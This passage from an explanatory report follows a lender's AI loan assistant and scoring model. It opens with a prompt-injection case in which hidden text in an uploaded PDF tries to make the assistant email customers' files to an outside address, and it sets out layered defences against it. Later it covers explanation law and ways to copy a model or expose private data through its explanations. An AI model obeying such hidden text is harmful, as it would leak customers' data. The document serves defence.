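Labels can reduce the number of approvals much further. Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 emails a year and ten of them are attacks. If employees approved every email and spent 15 seconds on each, the work would take 417 hours, and only one request in 10,000 would be an attack. If the labels allowed all but 500 emails to be sent without approval, and those 500 included the ten attacks, one request in 50 would be an attack. Employees could spend two minutes on each request and finish in about 17 hours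 a year.

The approval screen has to show the actual recipient, the attachments and where each came from. Ordinary software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a deceived assistant could describe a malicious email as a routine confirmation.

Who approves an action also matters. Before changing an applicant's phone number, it makes sense to ask the applicant, since a hidden instruction may have requested the change. The applicant's permission would be useless for sending out other customers' files, because the applicant may be the attacker.

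### The same PDF in a stronger design

If the applicant uploads the malicious PDF to an assistant with all of these protections, the software labels the file as an upload and gives the planner only the applicant's typed request. The planner chooses the income plan, and the reader returns a number. The hidden text can't make the assistant open other files or email an outside address, because the plan contains no such steps. It could still make the reader return a false income, which the employee should notice when comparing the figure with the payslip.

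If the applicant types the malicious request into the chat instead, the planner may write a harmful plan. The plan fails at the first file it isn't allowed to open, because the conversation's credential covers only the applicant's own application.

The attack is hardest to stop when a loan officer asks the assistant to summarise the PDF. The officer is allowed to open thousands of customers' files, so the authorisation check alone would not stop it. Separating the planner from the reader keeps the hidden text out of the plan. If a software bug let the text through, the email policy would block the message because the outside address is not among the files' permitted readers.

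These protections can fail together. If someone mistakenly listed an outside contractor as loan staff, both the authorisation check and the labels would let the contractor see customers' files. The lender should review its staff list as carefully as it reviews the assistant.

When the software blocks an email, it can record the reason:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person the assistant was working for | Loan officer 12 |
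| Planned task | Summarise an uploaded document |
| Attempted action | Email ten customer files |
| Source of the recipient's address | Uploaded PDF |
| Permitted readers | Loan staff |
| Decision | Blocked, because the recipient is not a permitted reader |

This explanation is more reliable than the model's own account of why it acted, because the software that blocked the email also recorded the rule it applied. An auditor can apply the same rule to the same labels and check the result. The record also shows that something went wrong earlier, since a summary task should never lead to an attempt to send an email. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early.

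The record explains the software's decision but not the model's behaviour, such as why the planner wrote a particular plan or why the reader extracted one number from a payslip rather than another. An applicant whose request the software blocks needs much less detail. The assistant can reply, "I can only send documents to the email address on your account", which is true and gives an attacker little information.

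## Deciding who receives which explanation

When the lender's software blocks an email, an auditor can read the full record, but the applicant sees only one sentence. The lender also has to decide how much each recipient sees when it refuses a loan. An explanation contains data about a person and a model, so the lender should control access to it as it would for any other record, first considering what the recipient needs to do.

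Labarta and colleagues designed an explanation system that gives developers full access for debugging and end users a selection of explanations. The software can check each person's permissions, limit how many explanations they request and log the requests.

The lender's own server has to select what each person receives. If the web page received the full explanation and hid most of it, anyone could read the hidden part in their browser. The assistant also gets only the applicant's version, because an attacker who deceives it can extract whatever it holds.

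### What each recipient needs

| Recipient | What they must be able to do | The least that is enough | What they should not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Correct a wrong fact, contest the refusal or decide what to change | The main reasons, the data used and its source, a change that would have led to approval, and a way to reach a person | The model's formula, fraud signals, other people's data |
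| Loan officer | Notice a score based on a wrong or unusual fact, and overrule it | The score, the limit, the main factors, the source of each figure and the model's known weaknesses | Files of applicants the officer is not handling, unlimited test runs |
| Security analyst | Find out whether someone tampered with the application or the model | Versions, hashes, changes to the record, alerts and requests for explanations | The contents of payslips and chats, unless a case requires them |
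| Auditor | Reproduce the decision and check that the explanation is true | A frozen copy of the model, the stored inputs, the letter and a sample of other decisions without names | Any power to change the live system, copies to take away |
| Regulator | Judge whether the lender obeyed the law | The legal basis, the letter, test results and anything the lender wants to withhold | Personal data unrelated to the inquiry |

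The lender should assume that anything it tells applicants will become public, since they can post its letters online. It also has little control over what a regulator receives. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work.

### The refused phone contract

If the lender has customers in the EU, the applicant has a legal right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), described what that explanation must contain.

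A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company had already told CK that certain social and demographic data counted equally towards her score. It went to court, arguing that trade-secret protection meant it didn't have to tell her more.

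The company lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had disclosed nothing new. CK took the council to Vienna's administrative court.

That court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account. She had good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit, but the actual assessment had led to CK being refused.

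The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required. The answer came more than five years after CK's first court victory.

CK's right depended on the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, and Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score. In SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. That case concerned an outside scoring company, so it doesn't settle whether the rules apply when a lender's employee reviews a score from the lender's own model. Relying on an officer who approves nearly every refusal the model suggests would still be risky for the lender.

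### Why the formula is neither required nor enough

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people contest an automated decision or give their view of it, which they can do only if they understand the reasons.

A company therefore can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose the lender's scoring model has 300 decision trees with 31 rules each. An applicant who received all 9,300 rules still wouldn't know whether to correct a figure or ask for a smaller loan. The company must still give an explanation, however complex the model is.

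The CJEU suggested telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, calls this a good method in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, but the CJEU said only that the Vienna court could find it sufficient. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A letter that said only "We would have approved $8,000" might therefore not be enough.

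The words "actually applied" rule out a simple explanation that is false. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, the company would have to explain the difference. But the CJEU did not require it to give her everything on the expert's list. Applicants can check their own data, but they can't tell from a letter whether the model used it as described. Someone with more access has to check that, so the lender needs the auditor's version as well as the applicant's.

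### How an authority weighs a claimed secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when giving access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

If the lender wants to keep secret the exact risk level above which it refuses loans, it first gives the applicant everything else, since a trade secret does not justify withholding all information. It must then give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which can order full, partial or no disclosure, depending on how much the applicant needs to exercise their rights. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal someone else's data, for example if a spouse's debts led to the refusal of a joint loan.

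In *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), the law firm CMS points out that the ruling leaves open how much a company must submit and what safeguards will protect what it submits. CMS thinks this uncertainty may deter companies from claiming trade secrets at all. Attackers could also steal the authority's copy. The lender should submit only the disputed information, through a secure channel, and could offer to let officials inspect the model on its own premises.

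On the day of the ruling, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Sweden against a bank that had cited trade secrets in refusing to disclose how it calculated a mortgage rate.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations should also help people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. It wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which the lender can easily do by including an explanation in every refusal letter. Helping applicants recognise breaches is much harder, because discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions, and an applicant sees one. The letter can tell applicants where to complain, but the auditor and the regulator have to make the comparison.

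### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including scoring people's credit. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses one. The lender is both the provider and the deployer of its scoring model.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its cybersecurity, known circumstances that could weaken either, and any features that help explain its output. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks, including data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by certain decisions made using these systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's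 role and "the main elements of the decision".

The Act entitles different recipients to different amounts of detail. If the lender bought a scoring model, the supplier would have to tell the lender about the model's known weaknesses. The lender would not have to share them with each applicant, and sharing them could help an attacker.

Article 50 requires the assistant's provider to make sure people know from the start of their first conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated content in a machine-readable format. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

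| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Tell deployers how to understand and use a high-risk system | December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems |
| 15 | Make a high-risk system accurate, robust and secure | December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems |
| 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI and mark generated content | August 2, 2026, but December 2, 2026, for marking by systems already on the market |
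| 86 | Explain a high-risk decision to the person it affects | August 2, 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

The dates for Articles 13 and 15 come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in which the European Parliament and Council postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The regulation's text dates the Parliament's position to June 16, 2026, and the Council's decision to June 29, as does the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as May 29 in its timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, but "May" is probably a slip for "June". The Parliament and Council signed the regulation on July 8, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24.

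The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the other main dates. The first prohibitions began on February 2, 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2025. New prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material began on December 2, 2026. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028.

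It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists August 2, 2026, and the new regulation did not postpone it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The regulation also exempts most systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. As worded, that exemption covers the whole Act except the prohibitions, so an applicant who invoked Article 86 against the lender's current model would probably face objections on both grounds. By March 2025, a court had referred questions about Article 86 to the CJEU, according to CMS.

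The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated refusals, so the lender has to provide those explanations now. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide that right, so it will probably help applicants most when an employee makes the final decision using the model's score.

### US refusal letters

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to request them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The reasons must be specific, so the creditor can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough.

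The US rule is easier to apply because nobody has to determine whether a decision was fully automated. The EU rule gives applicants more information, since they can ask how the company used their data. Swiss law is close to the EU's, and CDBF expects Swiss courts to interpret it similarly.

### Do explanations help people cheat?

A useful explanation tells loan applicants which changes to the model's inputs would improve their chances, and some may make those changes without becoming more likely to repay. If a refusal letter cites existing debts, one applicant might become a safer borrower by paying off a debt, while others might only appear safer after moving a debt into a spouse's name or forging a bank statement.

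This objection is weak when the lender can check the facts. Suppose 150 applicants a year respond to refusal letters that mention income by sending forged payslips. If staff catch half of the forgeries and each one they miss costs the lender $10,000, the lender loses $750,000. If it confirms salaries with employers and catches 98%, it misses three and loses $30,000. Leaving income out of the letters would help much less, because anyone can guess that a lender cares about income.

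In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures its design. Only the key, which users can replace, should need to be secret. Similarly, a sound lending rule should work even if everyone knows it. If the lender checks incomes, an applicant who learns that a loan requires an income of $40,000 still has to earn that much.

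If the model relies on facts that applicants can easily change and the lender can't verify, secrecy protects the lender only temporarily, because fraudsters can apply repeatedly and learn which facts matter. The lender would do better to drop those facts from the model or find a way to verify them.

### When a signal has to stay secret

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't work for some fraud signals. Suppose the lender notices that fraudsters often send ten applications from one phone within an hour. If it announces this, they can buy more phones to avoid the pattern. Verification can't replace the signal, because the lender uses the signal to decide which applications to verify.

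The lender should treat these signals like cryptographic keys, sharing them with few people and replacing them when they stop working. If a signal caught 40 fraudulent applications in January but only five in June, fraudsters have probably worked it out or moved on, so keeping it secret would protect very little.

Secret signals can also harm honest people, such as a large family that shares one phone. If the lender invents a different reason for refusing them, it deceives them and leaves them trying to fix the wrong problem. A true but limited message would be, "We could not confirm some details of your application. Please show your identity documents to a member of staff." The lender should offer this check to everyone it flags, since it doesn't know who is honest. At 20 minutes per check, 1,000 flagged applications a year would take about 333 hours.

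The lender can't keep information secret just by calling it a fraud signal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU considered trade secrets and other people's data but did not discuss fraud signals. The GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict access to information when necessary and proportionate. The lender therefore needs to find a legal rule that covers the signal or be ready to show it to the authority.

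### One refusal at five levels

Suppose an applicant asks for $14,000 and the scoring model puts the risk of default at 18%. The lender automatically refuses anyone above 12%, although an applicant can ask a loan officer to look again. The applicant receives this letter:

> We declined your application for $14,000. A computer system made this decision. It estimated that the risk that you would not repay was too high, mainly because the loan is large compared with your income, you already repay $640 a month, and you missed a payment in November. We took your income of $31,000 from the payslip you uploaded on March 3, and the other figures from your credit report. If you had asked for $8,000 and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan. If a figure is wrong, or you would like a person to review the decision, you can reply to this letter. You can also complain to the data protection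 authority.

Software fills in a fixed template for this letter. A language model might write more smoothly, but it could give the wrong reasons, as the one Pratama and Tseng tested did. Before the letter goes out, the software runs the application again with $8,000 to make sure the offer is true. An attacker can learn something about the model even from this one figure, so the lender gives a round number and limits how many explanations each person can request.

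If the applicant asks for a review, the loan officer sees more:

> The applicant's estimated risk is 18%, above the 12% limit. The average risk is 9%. Loan size compared with income added 6 points, existing repayments added 3 and the missed payment added 2. Six years in the same job subtracted 2. An employee has checked the income against the payslip. The model is less accurate for people with less than a year of credit history, but this applicant has nine years.

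If the applicant proves that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the software has to run the model again with the corrected record. The officer can't just subtract two points, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

The security analyst needs to know whether anyone interfered with the application, but not how much the applicant earns:

> The payslip's hash matches the original upload, and a scan found no hidden text. The assistant proposed one change to the income, and employee 31 confirmed it. Scoring model version 7 has a valid signature. The applicant has requested one explanation. There are no alerts.

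The auditor reruns the decision on the lender's premises and receives these results:

> Version 7 gives a risk of 18% with the stored data and 11.6% with a loan of $8,000, so the letter is correct on both points. In a sample of 500 refusals, 488 letters gave the same main reasons as a new calculation. A list of the other 12 follows.

The 488 matches show that the software copied the reasons correctly into the letters, but not that the attribution method found the right ones, so the auditor should also change the factors named in a letter and see whether the risk falls.

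If the applicant complains, the regulator receives the letter, the auditor's results and a statement about what the lender withheld:

> The lender automated this decision because it considers automation necessary for entering into loan contracts. It told the applicant the main reasons but withheld the 12% limit and the points for each factor, which it regards as trade secrets. Both are in a confidential annex so you can decide whether the applicant should receive them.

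The regulator may reject either claim. It could find, for example, that an employee could easily have made the decision, or that the applicant needs the points to contest it.

The software produces all five versions from the same stored record, so that the officer and the applicant don't receive conflicting reasons. If the officer corrects the missed payment entry in that record, the software updates every version but keeps the old ones, because the regulator may need to see what the applicant originally received.

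## What explanations of decisions reveal to attackers

A lender's letter explaining why it refused a loan contains information about the application, the scoring model, and the past borrowers whose records trained the model. Attackers can use that information to copy the model (model extraction), identify people in its training data (membership inference), or reconstruct private inputs such as an applicant's income (model inversion).

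*SoK*, by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, compares 25 studies of these attacks. About half are on extraction, and only four are on inversion.

### How much an explanation adds

An attacker can learn a lot from a model's decisions alone, so a successful attack doesn't prove that explanations helped. *SoK* therefore compares the same attack with and without them and calls the difference marginal leakage:

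Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here *M* is the success of attack *A*, *o* is the model's prediction, *e* is the explanation, *K* is what the attacker already knows and *Q* is the number of queries the attacker can make. If an attacker's copy of a model agrees with the original in 90% of cases when the attacker has explanations and 85% when the attacker doesn't, the marginal leakage is 5 percentage points.

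Marginal leakage can also be measured as the number of queries an explanation saves an attacker. The lender wrote in its letter that it would have approved $8,000 instead of $14,000. Without that sentence, an attacker could find the figure by applying again for other amounts. Searching the 13 whole thousands below $14,000 by halving the range each time would take about four applications, all of which the sentence saves.

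Many studies don't isolate how much explanations help an attacker. One membership attack that the survey covers combined explanations with a new way of querying the model. When the researchers removed the explanations, the attack still did much better than older ones.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

The survey identifies five ways in which an attacker can get an explanation. Turning off the explanation feature reliably stops only one of them.

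| How the attacker gets it | Example at the lender | If the lender stops issuing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the system | A fraudster applies for a loan and reads the refusal letter | The attack stops |
| Deriving it from the system's predictions | A competitor trains a rough copy of the model and runs SHAP on the copy | The attack continues |
| Obtaining another person's explanation | A thief steals a loan officer's report on an applicant | Old reports remain useful |
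| Using privileged access | An engineer looks up which training records most influenced a score | The attack continues |
| Using a published explanation of the whole model | A competitor downloads a simplified model that the lender released | Existing copies remain useful |

The lender has a legal duty to explain refusals, so it couldn't turn the feature off completely anyway.

### Copying a linear model with two applications

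Suppose the lender replaced its decision trees with a linear score, which multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a fixed weight *wᵢ* and adds the results. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, the attribution for each input is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

where *meanᵢ* is the average value of that input in the data SHAP uses for comparison. An attacker with the attributions for two applications, *x* and *x′*, can subtract one from the other. The unknown average cancels out:

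φᵢ − φᵢ′ = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), so wᵢ = (φᵢ − φᵢ′) / (xᵢ − xᵢ′)

The loan officer saw the attributions for the applicant with an 18% risk of default. Suppose a fraudster obtains those figures and the exact attributions for a second application that differs in every input.

| Input | First application | φ | Second application | φ′ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a percentage of income | 45 | 6.0 | 30 | 1.0 | 5.0 / 15 = 0.333 |
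| Monthly repayments, in dollars | 640 | 3.0 | 140 | −2.0 | 5.0 / 500 = 0.01 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 / 1 = 2.5 |
| Years in the same job | 6 | −2.0 | 2 | 1.2 | −3.2 / 4 = −0.8 |

The fraudster can now calculate the averages too. For the loan percentage, the average is 45 − 6.0/0.333, or 27. The officer's report also gives the average risk, 9%, and the limit, 12%. With these numbers, the fraudster can score any application without contacting the lender. For example, this applicant could have borrowed up to 27% of a $31,000 income, or $8,370, although the letter disclosed only the round figure of $8,000.

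Two applications would be enough even if the model had 100 inputs. The method doesn't work on the lender's actual model, because a set of decision trees has no fixed weights to recover.

### What rounding and ranked reasons change

If the report rounds each attribution to a whole point, each can be off by up to half a point, and the difference between two by up to a full point. For the input "years in the same job", the fraudster would see −2 and 1 and calculate a weight of −0.75 instead of −0.8. The largest possible error is one point divided by the gap between the two inputs, so it is 0.25 for a gap of four years and 0.05 for a gap of 20 years.

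Rounding therefore does little against an attacker who can choose the inputs freely. It works better if the lender checks facts, because a fraudster who has to prove 20 years in a job can't easily make the gap that wide.

Ranked reasons reveal less. The applicant's letter lists loan size before existing repayments, so the reader learns that loan size counted for more, but not by how much. An attacker could submit applications with increasing repayments until the order changed. At that point the two contributions would be almost equal, which gives the attacker one equation. Narrowing the range that contains this point from $3,200 to $25 takes seven applications, so copying the four-input model this way would take dozens of applications instead of two.

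In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different use of rankings, taken from an earlier attack called Autolycus. The attacker changes the inputs that LIME or SHAP ranks highest and queries the model again. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, choosing inputs by rank had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. This is good evidence that rankings are a weak guide for that attack, but it doesn't rule out the slower method of looking for changes in the order.

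### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary separates the applications it approves from those it refuses. A counterfactual usually lies on or near this boundary, which is where an attacker most needs information.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can be enough to extract a linear model. If the system finds the nearest approved application by straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the path's direction gives the relative sizes of all the weights. If the system instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes to the inputs, an attacker needs one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or five for the model above. If the counterfactuals include a known safety margin, the attacker needs twice as many queries.

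The proof assumes that the system returns the exact nearest point, that inputs can take any value and that the attacker knows how the system measures distance. The lender's letter changes only the loan size and rounds the result, so it reveals much less than the proof's counterfactuals.

### Copying more complex models

Some explanations consist of gradients, which show how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so the explanation reveals them. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) copied a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The copy needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the queries returned gradients, compared with 1,000 when they returned only predictions. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered images, a common way to make them easier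 to read, gave almost no protection. For two larger image models, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used data closer to the lender's. One of their targets was a neural network that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attacker knew how common each value of each input was, but not how the inputs were related. After 1,000 queries, each returning a counterfactual, the attacker's copy agreed with the original on about 93% of test cases. An attacker who knew nothing about the data reached about 85%. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, an attacker with similar data needed only 100 queries to reach 97%.

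By comparison, an ordinary attack on the census model reached only 81% after 8,059 queries. This comparison probably makes counterfactuals look more powerful than they are, because the ordinary attack's copy may have given everyone the same answer. Its accuracy was 76%, almost exactly the share of people in the census data who earn $50,000 or less. With a better ordinary attack, less of the leakage would have been attributable to the counterfactuals.

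*CUTPURSE* shows that an attack without explanations can copy a model more closely than one that uses them. By default, LIME divides each numerical input into four ranges, such as four income brackets, and Magara and colleagues found that knowing where those ranges begin and end could raise a copy's fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But LIME calculates the ranges from the data behind the explanation, not from the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same ones. CUTPURSE does this and also searches for the decision boundary. For models with numerical inputs, it beat Autolycus by 7.0 points without requesting any explanations, even though Autolycus received LIME's ranges.

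Hiding LIME's ranges would therefore do little to protect a model. However, the attacker in these tests knew what kind of model the target was and received its probabilities as well as its decisions, whereas the lender's applicants don't see probabilities.

### Identifying people in the training data

A model often fits its training records more closely than new ones, so the training records tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. An attacker can estimate that distance from the size of the change in a counterfactual.

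In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that uses brainwave readings to detect whether a person's eyes are open. They trained imitation models on known records to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and new ones. The attack told the two apart with 58% accuracy without counterfactual explanations and 77% with them, so the explanations added 19 percentage points.

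Results on credit data are weaker. *SoK* reports an attack on a model trained on home-equity credit data that identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. At those rates, an attacker who checked 1,000 people, 100 of whom had borrowed from the lender, would correctly flag about five borrowers and wrongly flag nine other people. Several versions of the attack on other datasets did little better than guessing.

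LIME can also leak membership, although an earlier study had found it of little use to attackers. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME's linear formula to estimate how far a record is from the model's decision boundary. The attacker first calibrates the method on as few as 30 records whose membership is known, then needs only one query per target. The attack's best success rate was 95%.

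### Recovering an applicant's data from a report

An explanation can also expose someone who was never in the training data. Suppose a thief steals a loan officer's report that lists the attributions but not the applicant's monthly repayments. If the model is linear and the thief has worked out its weights and averages, the thief can calculate that the repayments are 340 + 3.0/0.01, or $640, and that the loan is 27 + 6.0/0.333, or 45%, of the applicant's income. If the report also gives the loan amount, $14,000, the applicant's income must be about $31,000.

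*SoK* describes a similar attack on more complex models. The attacker sends invented records to a service, learns how its SHAP values relate to the inputs, and then reconstructs another customer's inputs from a leaked report. Researchers demonstrated it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They were most reliable at recovering the most important inputs, which an explanation is meant to highlight.

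Removing sensitive information from a model's inputs may not keep that information private. In another study, attackers inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs were correlated with it.

### Why the results can't be ranked

| Study | What the model predicts | Result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
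| Milli and colleagues | Which digit an image shows | 95% | How often the copy reads the digit correctly |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | About 93% | How often the copy agrees with the original |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | Whether someone's eyes are open | 77% | How often the attacker is right about membership |

The 95% figure doesn't mean that gradients are more dangerous than counterfactuals, because the studies measure different kinds of success against different models, and the attackers start with different knowledge. A 77% chance of exposing someone's medical history could be far worse than a 95% accurate copy of a digit reader.

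Queries also differ in how much information they return and how much computation they require. One gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers, whereas a refusal letter contains a few reasons and one loan amount. One request for a SHAP explanation may make the service run its model hundreds of times. To rank explanations fairly, researchers would need to test several kinds on the same model, with the same attacker and number of queries.

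### Giving less detail and limiting queries

The simplest defence is to release less information. The lender can give reasons instead of points, and one counterfactual instead of several. Aïvodji and colleagues found that copies of a model improved when the service returned more counterfactuals per query. But if the only suggestion is to reduce the loan, an applicant who can't do that might have found a different one more useful, such as paying off a debt.

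Adding a little noise to explanations is a less reliable protection than leaving information out. In one extraction study in *SoK*, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied model by no more than 0.65 percentage points. An attacker may also be able to request the same explanation repeatedly and average out the noise.

Query limits make a model harder to copy. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack is hard to detect because it needs few queries and can send them all at once, without adjusting each one to the last answer. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. Query limits are even less effective against Hamdache and colleagues' attack, which needs only one query per target.

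The lender has an advantage over an online prediction service, because every query is a loan application and the lender checks each applicant's identity. To use the one-query attack on a neighbour, an attacker would have to apply in the neighbour's name.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. A training method *T* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

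P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. If δ is negligible, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee is weak.

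The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to limit each record's influence on every training step and add random noise, which can make the model less accurate. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' brainwave test, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when ε was 1, and to 90% when ε was 10. The counterfactuals still required changes of about the same size.

An explanation calculated only from a differentially private model can't weaken the privacy guarantee. But in the same study, when ε was 3, releasing counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. One likely reason is that the program generating the counterfactuals used the training data directly, and the guarantee didn't cover this use. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the 27% is odd, since random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right. The lender should still check what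 data its explanation software uses.

Differential privacy in training doesn't prevent someone from copying the model. It also doesn't protect a new applicant if a thief steals their report, because that applicant's record wasn't in the training data.

### Protecting stored reports

Access control is the most direct defence against the theft of reports. The lender can encrypt them, restrict who may open them, log each access and delete them when it no longer needs them. These measures leave the explanations just as useful to the people allowed to read them. But they don't help if applicants post their own letters online, so the letters should contain no detailed attributions.

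### DeepLeak

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce membership leakage without retraining the model. For explanation methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, their software searches for settings that leak less while keeping the explanations stable. For methods without such settings, it caps extreme attributions, sets weak ones to zero and adds noise.

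One study tested 15 methods on three sets of images and measured what share of the training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records. On images of traffic signs, hardening reduced this share from 28.83% to 0.29% for SHAP. For Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a prediction stays the same, the share fell from 80.80% to zero on traffic signs, but only from 43.32% to 20.02% on everyday objects.

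The starting figures may be too high. The researchers trained the stronger attack with non-members from a different kind of data than the members, so it may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of data apart. When they trained a version of the attack on members and non-members from the same kind of data, it identified at most 0.52% of members.

It is also unclear how much hardening degrades the explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of no more than 3.3%, but they measured only stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that gave every applicant the same reasons would be perfectly stable but useless. Their procedure also tests settings against an existing attack model, so an attacker who trained a new one on the hardened explanations might do better.

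DeepLeak offers no formal guarantee, and its test results on images may not apply to loan applications. Evidence from finance is still limited. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) notes that researchers had not examined SHAP leakage in financial models that several institutions train together without pooling their records.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Cost to explanations |
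|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed output | The model and the applicant's data | Anything an attacker can learn from decisions | Applicants get less help |
| Query limits | The model | Attacks that use few queries, many accounts or stolen reports | Some honest applicants have to wait |
| Differentially private training | People in the training data | The model and new applicants' data | Small in the brainwave test, but the model was less accurate |
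| Access control | People described in stored reports | Reports that applicants share and attackers' own queries | None for authorised readers |
| DeepLeak's hardening | People in the training data | The model and new applicants' data | Uncertain |

The main finding of *SoK* is that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Exact SHAP values let an attacker recover a linear model in two queries, but SHAP rankings gave attackers no consistent advantage in *CUTPURSE*. Before choosing a defence, an operator therefore has to decide what it is protecting and work out how an attacker could obtain the explanation.

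### What the lender chooses

The lender keeps its refusal letter unchanged, without points for each reason. It limits each applicant to three automated explanations a year, and a member of staff handles any further requests. It provides no public tool for testing invented applications.

These limits won't stop a determined competitor. At three explanations per person, an attack with 1,000 queries would need 334 identities, but one with 100 queries would need only 34, which an organised group could probably obtain. The letters reveal less than the counterfactuals in Aïvodji's experiments, so 100 queries may not be enough. Still, the lender assumes that someone could eventually build a rough copy of its scoring model, and it relies on checking incomes and debts to stop fraud. It keeps its secret fraud signals out of the model, so a copy wouldn't contain them.

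Loan officers still see the points, which they need for their reviews. The lender treats their reports as carefully as payslips. Officers can read a report on screen but can't email or download it.

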